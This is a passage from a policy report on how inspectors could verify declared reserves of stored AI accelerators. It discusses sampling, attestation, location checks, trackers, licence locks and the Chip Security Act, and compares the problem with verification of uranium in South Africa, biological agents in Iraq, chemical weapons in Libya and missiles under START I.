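Opening crates is the slowest part of an inspection. Accelerators would probably go missing as whole racks, so inspectors learn little more from counting several in a crate than from counting one. If 10 of the 1,000 racks are gone, inspectors have to look into 258 crates for a 95% chance of finding an empty one. If the crates are sealed, inspectors can check only the seals on most of those 258 and open a few, plus any with a damaged seal.

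Inspectors can also spread the checks over time. With 100 new random checks a month, they have a 63% chance of detecting a 1% loss in the first month and a 95% chance by the end of the third. The owner must not know in advance which crates the inspectors will choose or when they will come, and Baker would also have inspectors watch the exits while they work. A single missing chip may be a clerical error, so inspectors would naturally take a larger sample before accusing anyone.

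### Why sampling can't find undeclared chips

Sampling declared chips can test whether a declaration is correct, but not whether it is complete. Suppose a party owns 2,000 racks and declares 1,000 of them. Inspectors could check all 72,000 declared accelerators and find every one in its place. The share of declared chips that are missing, m in the formula, would then be zero, so the chance of finding a gap would be zero however many checks inspectors made.

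Inspectors can partly make up for this by also picking crates on the warehouse floor and checking whether their contents are in the registry. Baker's "undeclared item inspections" do this at data centres, and include searches of areas that supposedly contain no chips. Such a search can expose extra racks at a declared site. If the other 1,000 racks are in a different building, inspectors need manufacturing and sales records, or an informant, to find out about them.

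### Is it a real accelerator?

Inspectors also have to rule out an empty or dummy module with a genuine label. Weight is weak evidence, because much of a 29 kg compute tray is metal and cooling parts. An X-ray image is better, since a Blackwell accelerator should show two large dies beside eight stacks of memory. But a module that failed its factory tests could look the same, and inspectors would have to turn it on to tell that it doesn't work.

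Powering up a sample would add proof of identity and performance. To check identity, inspectors could use the attestation built into recent Nvidia chips. According to Nvidia, its Fleet Intelligence software takes measurements from a running chip, and the chip signs them with a certificate stored on the device. A remote Nvidia service then compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or fail. Copying a chip's label would not be enough to produce a valid signature. The service can attest Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not older Hopper chips, so it would work for the example reserve but not for a store of H100s.

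A rival government might not want to rely on an American company's servers to check the chips. Inspectors could instead bring a calculation whose result they already know, run it on a tray with no network connection, and time it. Only working hardware of about the declared speed would finish on time.

The test takes some effort because a tray from a GB200 rack needs roughly 7 kW and a supply of coolant, and technicians have to drain and dry it before it goes back into storage. Inspectors could therefore count many modules and power up only a few. If a tenth of the reserve were dummies, 29 tests would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one, and if half were, five tests would be enough.

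A store is in one respect easier to inspect than a working data centre, because new chips in crates contain nobody's data or models. Harack and colleagues call the trade-off between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements, since openness about computing can expose secrets. At a store, the only secrets are the reserve's location and size, which the owner has already given to inspectors.

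### Why location checks fail without power

Location checks built into chips use the time a signal takes to travel. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second, which limits how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ ½ × 200,000 km/s × reply time

A chip connected by fibre that replies within 10 milliseconds is less than 1,000 km from the server. Servers in several places can narrow down the area. Nvidia's software also uses the time a chip takes to communicate with the company's servers, according to TechInformed. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* quotes an Nvidia official comparing its accuracy with that of other internet-based location services. For a treaty, Scher and Thiergart worry most about the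 secret key, because anyone who extracted it could make another chip answer from a false location.

A chip without power can't receive the verifier's number or sign it. Nvidia's software runs on the server around the chip, so the server must also be on and connected. A crated accelerator therefore can't reply, wherever it is. Neither can a chip that has failed or one that is running at a site cut off from outside networks, so a missing reply doesn't even show that a chip is idle.

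Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that Nvidia's tool nonetheless covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about 1% of the number Nvidia has sold in 2025 and 2026. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs. It also said it would keep checking customers' sites after shipment, which is the part of the programme that is useful for chips in storage.

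### The Chip Security Act

American law may soon require some form of location check for exported chips. The Chip Security Act dates from May 2025, and a House committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, a copy of the official record. It is one of three chip bills that Congress may add to the annual defence bill. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed the chip measures on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last one needed. The Act was not law as of 5 December.

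Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) says companies could comply through inspections, company statements, or signals that a GPU sends when it comes online. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet them. The doubts are about signals from running chips, not warehouse inspections, which need no new technology.

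*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a reader without legal experience, quotes the act's March text, which lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved destination as one permitted mechanism. This is the option that would work for crated chips. Rehman objects that the text doesn't require the visits to be random or at short notice, which would give a violator time to prepare. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and have up to a year to impose it, and could presumably add such a requirement when it writes the rules.

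Even a strict version would not limit how many chips could be held in reserve. The Act covers chips that go to or move within foreign countries, and aims to stop them from reaching forbidden destinations. An approved buyer could store any number of accelerators at an approved address, and the Act would not cover chips that never left the United States.

### What to do about silent chips

Stored chips can't respond without power. An agreement could deal with this by sending inspectors when a chip stops responding, attaching a separate tracker with its own battery, or requiring a licence that expires. There are objections to all three, and to ordinary inspections.

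| Option | Works on chips already sold? | Security objection | Sovereignty objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seals, cameras and random checks | Yes, if declared | Inspectors learn where the reserve is and how large it is | Foreign officials enter at short notice |
| Inspection after silence | Only models that can prove their identity and location | Outsiders learn which chips are running and roughly where | Secret sites must connect to a foreign server or accept visits |
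| Battery-powered trackers | Yes, if declared | A transmitter could lead an attacker to the store | A foreign device sends signals from inside the country |
| Expiring licences | Only after a hardware refit | A stolen signing key could unlock forbidden chips | An outside body can stop a state from using its own chips |

Wasil and colleagues expect a state's willingness to accept intrusive methods to depend on how much it distrusts other states and how seriously it takes the risks of AI.

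**Inspection after silence.** Visiting every silent chip would overwhelm inspectors, because so many chips are waiting to be installed at any time. If owners first declare which of their chips are in storage and where, inspectors can check a sample of those stores and investigate only the chips whose silence is unexplained. An owner with 72,000 silent accelerators would then have to put them in a declared warehouse or explain where they were.

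The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says location checks of this kind protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. A reply needs to reveal only a chip's approximate location, but regular replies from thousands of chips would also show how much computing a country was using and when. Military and intelligence sites usually keep their most sensitive computers off outside networks, so their chips would never reply. If the agreement exempted those sites, a party could keep a reserve of chips there.

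**Battery-powered trackers.** Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had secretly placed trackers in selected shipments of AI chips that they thought were at high risk of diversion to China. The report, carried in The Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), describes trackers as a decades-old tool for enforcing export controls. They can help build cases against smugglers. Dell said it was not aware of any such government programme, and Nvidia said it doesn't install secret tracking devices in its products.

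A treaty would need trackers that the owner knows about and both sides have examined. Power is not a serious obstacle. As an illustration, a tracker that sleeps most of the time and draws 0.2 milliamperes on average would run for 50,000 hours, or 5.7 years, on a 10 ampere-hour battery. Metal racks and roofs weaken radio signals, so the store might need its own receiver. The main weakness is that a tracker reports its own position, not the chip's, so inspectors would have to fix the tracker to the rack with a seal and check the seal on their visits. In a well-run store, a tracker therefore adds little more than an early alarm between visits. It is more useful during transport, when inspectors can't watch the crates.

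A chip with a licensing lock runs only while it holds a valid permit from a regulator. Permits expire during long storage, so the owner must request new ones before using the stored chips. The regulator therefore learns that the chips are about to come into use, possibly before they have done any calculations.

Enforcing an expiry date requires a trustworthy clock, and a clock in a stored machine may stop when its coin cell dies. A better design would require a new permit every time the chip starts up. The chip would generate a random number and stay locked until the regulator signed it, so an old permit would not work and the chip would not need to track the date.

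No accelerator on sale is known to have such a lock. Wccftech reports that Nvidia's location software is optional and has no kill switch, and Nvidia says the program cannot change the server's settings. Foster plans a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. Scher and Thiergart think new chips with strong enough security are at least two years away. A quicker route would be to put each existing accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small security processor, which could also enforce licences. They expect this to take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and fit. A declared reserve would be convenient to start with, because its chips are idle and in one place.

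The hardest question is who signs the permits. Requiring signatures from two rival governments would let either one shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign, while requiring only one signature would let each government approve its own violations. A neutral regulator would avoid this deadlock, but both sides would have to trust its staff and computer security. China is likely to be especially wary. Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* reports that Chinese authorities have already accused Nvidia of putting backdoors and kill switches in its chips, which the company denies.

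Unlike seals, trackers and random checks, licences could restrict the use of chips hidden from inspectors. If every new chip left the factory locked, a party that hid some would still need permits to use them. The lock would have no effect on chips made before it existed, or on chips from a factory that left it out.

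## How did earlier arms agreements deal with stored items that are hard to see?

Arms inspectors have dealt best with hidden stocks when they had records written before anyone had a reason to falsify them, or records that the inspected state did not control. In South Africa, old plant records let inspectors check a declaration covering some 15 years of uranium production. In Iraq, evidence of foreign purchases exposed a biological weapons programme that inspectors on the ground had missed for years. Libya declared its chemical weapons voluntarily but left some out. Under the START I treaty, American inspectors watched the gate of a missile factory, so they could count new missiles themselves.

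### South Africa's uranium

South Africa secretly built six nuclear devices and made the uranium core for a seventh. It then took them apart, melted down the highly enriched uranium, and in September 1991 signed an inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It declared its stock of this uranium but did not explain what the uranium had been for, and the agreement did not require it to. Inspectors could measure the declared uranium, but they also had to find out whether South Africa had made more.

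IAEA inspectors looked for the answer in the records of South Africa's two enrichment plants. South Africa at first offered only the operating records of the smaller one, the pilot plant. The IAEA asked for more and received both plants' accounts, records of uranium imports, and figures for the pilot plant's electricity use since 1980. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the rules required states to keep such records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. According to a training text from PNNL, an American national laboratory, inspectors could assess the completeness of South Africa's declaration only because these older records happened to have been kept.

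The uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant must come out in the enriched product, the depleted leftovers or the waste, so inspectors could draw up a material balance for each of South Africa's two enrichment plants. At first neither plant's figures balanced. The likely cause was the depleted uranium, which managers had measured less carefully because it was worth little. South Africa also withheld some shipping documents to protect its suppliers. Even so, the inspectors reported in September 1992 that they had found no evidence of missing material.

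The team then made four more visits and examined many thousands of records to work out how much highly enriched uranium the pilot plant could have produced. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that this amount was consistent with the declaration, and that the pilot plant's balance now agreed within normal uncertainty. The larger plant's discrepancy was still unresolved, but that plant was designed to make only low-enriched uranium.

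Site visits revealed less. In 1992 the team followed up information about Vastrap, an air force range in the Kalahari Desert. It saw a metal building that its hosts described as a store and workshop, and found no evidence of nuclear tests. In March 1993 South Africa's president announced that the country had built nuclear weapons, and inspectors learned that the programme had dug two test shafts at Vastrap in the 1970s, which the 1992 report had not mentioned.

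An audit found that all the highly enriched uranium supplied to the weapons programme had come back before the inspection agreement took effect. Inspectors had therefore verified the correct quantity of uranium before South Africa admitted what it had been used for. They had less evidence about the weapons, because officials had finished destroying most of the secret documents the day before the announcement.

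The main uranium result took 22 months from the first inspection, but the formal process lasted much longer. Kelley, a former inspector who worked on the case, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that the IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was accounted for. Kelley also writes that the country's statements about its weapons proved true as far as anyone could determine. The IAEA later lost its own files on the daily work in South Africa. Staff found some of them in 2008, but those were then shredded.

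### Iraq's growth media

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. A new inspectorate, UNSCOM, had the right to go almost anywhere. Iraq first denied having any biological weapons programme, then admitted only to a small research project with ten staff.

UNSCOM inspectors visited Al Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons factory, in September 1991. They noticed its bunkers and air defences, but a laboratory found no trace of biological agents in their samples. Inspectors also saw bombs made for biological agents and mistook them for chemical ones. According to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), a history by UNSCOM's successor, tips from foreign governments did not mention Al Hakam, and none of the sites inspected on those tips had been part of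 the biological weapons programme.

The breakthrough came in late 1994, when UNSCOM discovered that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria, in 1988. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), UNSCOM tried that autumn to draw up a material balance for growth media and equipment, then interviewed more than 50 Iraqis. In December it asked several governments for sales information. The news agency JTA reported that Israel provided documents on 10 tons sold by a British company.

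Iraq said it had bought the media for hospitals, which use them to diagnose infections. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), from April of that year, shows why inspectors did not believe this. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so 39 tonnes would have lasted at least 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four or five years. The media also came in drums of 25 to 100 kg, although hospitals normally need packs of 1 kg or less because an opened pack spoils quickly.

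Inspectors found 22 tonnes still in storage. Iraq claimed that the other 17 had gone to hospitals, where rioters had destroyed them along with the paperwork. It produced documents to support this, then admitted it had "recreated" them. UNSCOM's final report, attached to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives* (1999), adds that Iraq had forged import papers and asked health departments to sign fake receipts.

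These forgeries could not change what foreign sellers knew, and even a failed purchase could leave evidence abroad. For example, Iraq denied trying to order dangerous strains of anthrax, but the potential supplier confirmed the attempt.

On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, but still denied putting them into weapons. Five weeks later Hussein Kamel, the general who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. A second United Nations *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), from October, reports that within ten days Iraq admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, and that UNSCOM soon obtained a large store of documents. The purchases had exposed the programme, but Iraq disclosed the weapons only after an insider left, four years into the inspections.

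Nasir Hindawi, a former head of the programme, also confirmed the deception. In a 2003 interview cited in The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, he said he had been told to present Al Hakam as peaceful.

### Why Iraq's accounts stayed open

UNSCOM had shown that Iraq had a secret programme but could not confirm that all of it was gone. In 1991 Iraq had destroyed many weapons without inspectors present, and it later gave false accounts of what it had destroyed. It reported destroying 89 missiles instead of the actual 83, to hide that it had been making its own missile engines. At another site, inspectors counted 43 nosecones from destroyed warheads, and Iraq later admitted planting about 25 of them. In its final report, UNSCOM wrote that it could not draw up a biological material balance because it had no firm figures for either side of the balance.

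Iraq's account of its chemical weapons had similar gaps. In 1998 an inspector found a document suggesting that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared, so more might have been left over. Iraq also claimed to have lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent, and argued that they no longer mattered because the agent would have decayed. Inspectors then recovered a dozen mustard shells from a former storage site and found that the agent was still 94–97% pure after seven years. An owner of missing accelerators might similarly argue that they were too old to count, and a verifier should not accept this without testing comparable chips.

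Many people took the gaps as a sign that Iraq was still hiding weapons, and this belief helped justify the American-led invasion of 2003. Searches afterward found no hidden stockpiles. UNMOVIC concluded in 2006 that Iraq had apparently destroyed all its bulk biological agents in 1991. Inspectors had found remains of 128 of the 157 biological bombs that Iraq said it had destroyed at one firing range, but could not account for the rest.

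The missing records made it almost impossible for Iraq to prove its claims, even the true ones. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* calls proving a negative "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections". Because a bookkeeping error could likewise leave a country under suspicion indefinitely, an agreement on accelerators should settle in advance how large an unexplained gap justifies further inspections and what evidence would be enough to resolve it.

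### Libya's undeclared shells

In the same document, UNMOVIC contrasts Iraq with South Africa and Libya, whose declarations were accepted after they had admitted their programmes and invited inspectors. Accepting Libya's declaration on chemical weapons turned out to be premature.

Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in early 2004. It declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent and more than 3,500 unfilled bombs, and destroyed the bombs within weeks under international supervision. Just under half of the mustard agent remained when rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. Late that year the new government reported chemical weapons that Gaddafi's government had never declared, including several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard. Inspectors confirmed the find in January 2012, and Libya finished destroying its mustard agent two years later.

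Libya's hidden stock of weapons was small compared with its declared one, but it stayed secret for more than seven years, until after a change of government. Libya's cooperation had helped inspectors check the declared weapons but had not helped them find the hidden ones.

Intelligence on Libya's suppliers had gaps too. Kelley writes that Western agencies knew a lot about Libya's dealings with the Khan network, which sold nuclear technology, but were surprised to learn that Libya had also received plans for a nuclear device.

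### START I and the factory gate

Satellites can easily count missiles in fixed silos, but missiles carried on trucks or trains can move, and spare ones can be stored in a shed. START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited each side to 250 non-deployed missiles for mobile launchers. This is probably the closest precedent for a limit on stored accelerators, because it capped weapons that were not ready for use.

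Each mobile missile had a unique identifier, which its owner declared and inspectors could read during visits. American inspectors also lived next to the missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia and monitored its gate around the clock, as they had since 1988 under an earlier treaty. They could check vehicles large enough to carry a missile. This gave the United States its own count of new missiles to compare with the Russian declarations. Inspectors could not count missiles that had left the plant before monitoring began, so for those the United States had to rely on the initial declaration, site visits and intelligence.

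START was in force from 1994 to 2009, and Baker lists it among the nuclear verification systems with no known major failures. The few known attempts at serious violations, such as the development of a banned missile type, were all detected. That is a good record, but it would not include violations that nobody discovered.

### How accelerators compare

| Item | Trace in storage | Typical quantity | Civilian use | How long it stays useful | Who makes it |
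| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highly enriched uranium | Weak radiation, detectable close up | Hundreds of kilograms in South Africa | Reactor fuel, medical isotopes | Indefinitely | A few large plants |
| Growth media | None | 39 tonnes in Iraq | Hospitals, laboratories | Guaranteed for four or five years | Commercial suppliers |
| Mustard shells | Toxic contents that a sample can identify | Hundreds hidden in Libya | None | At least seven years | State factories |
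| Mobile missiles | Large size | Hundreds | Almost none | A decade or more | A few known plants |
| Accelerators | Almost none | About 10 million sold by Nvidia in 2025 and 2026 | Most are for civilian use | Years, but newer chips soon reduce their value | A few companies, mostly using TSMC |

For counting, accelerators are most like missiles because each is a separate object with its own serial number, whereas an owner can melt, divide or blend uranium. Accelerators also come from a small number of plants, so inspectors could watch production as they did at Votkinsk. However, they could not use a vehicle's size to tell whether it might be carrying accelerators. Nvidia is likely to sell about 16,000 accelerators a day this year, and a single lorry can carry thousands. Inspectors would need access to the production records inside the plant as well as a post at the gate.

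Civilian demand for AI chips makes the success in Iraq much harder to repeat. Iraq's purchase of growth media was suspicious because it was nearly 200 times what its hospitals used in a year. The example reserve would be only 9% of the chips held by a country with 2 million H100-equivalents. A company could explain, often truthfully, that a surplus that small was the result of building delays or was meant for expected growth.

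Chip obsolescence partly makes up for slow inspections, unless production is frozen. If world capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, the example reserve's share of it would fall from 1.2% to about 0.03% in four years, the time it took to expose Iraq's biological programme. Enriched uranium does not become obsolete in this way, which is one reason the IAEA could keep working on South Africa's accounts for so long.

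### Baker's case for optimism

Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements through chips would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. For example, governments might want to keep the locations of their data centres secret, but nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. They also accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, where more was at stake. An agreement on accelerators could similarly start with less sensitive commercial stores.

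One necessary preparation is a method of inspecting chips that does not expose the owner's data, though new chips in crates hold none.

Baker also acknowledges that the comparison has limits, since states are probably less willing to accept costly inspections for AI than for nuclear weapons, though this could change as the risks become more pressing. Nuclear inspections also have a mixed record. The IAEA's older system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections, and governments greatly strengthened the system as a result.

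The stronger system still relies on intelligence agencies to suggest where undeclared facilities might be, and the comparison with stored AI chips is weakest here. Satellites and spies can look for signs of an enrichment plant or reactor, but a warehouse of unpowered chips gives them very little to find. Nuclear experience is therefore a reason for optimism about checking declared stores, but much less so about finding secret ones.

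### When was confidence justified?

The IAEA was confident about South Africa's uranium because several sets of records agreed. Plant staff had written most of them years before the country decided to join the treaty, so hiding a large amount of uranium would have meant altering the feed, product and electricity figures consistently. South Africa also let inspectors visit every place they asked to. No later discovery has contradicted the result. Even so, in the *Director General's Statement on the Occasion of the Presentation*, the IAEA warned of the "difficulty, indeed impossibility" of categorical statements in such work.

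UNSCOM was too confident about Iraq at first. In June 1995 it told the Security Council that it had achieved most of what was required on chemical weapons and missiles. By October it had evidence that Iraq had made the nerve agent VX on an industrial scale. UNSCOM later explained that it had generally reached its early positive conclusions by taking Iraq's declarations at face value. Outsiders made the same mistake with Libya, whose cooperative government had given them an incomplete list. After 1995, inspectors in Iraq made the opposite error and kept looking for weapons that had probably been gone since 1991.

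In these cases, the best evidence that a declaration was complete was a record of production or purchases that the declaring government had not prepared for the inspectors, and even that left some uncertainty. Neither the government's cooperation nor a large number of inspections was good evidence. For AI chips, such records would have to go back to before the agreement. South Africa's plants happened to keep their records about three times as long as the rules required. Governments could require chip companies to keep their records for 15 years without waiting for a treaty.
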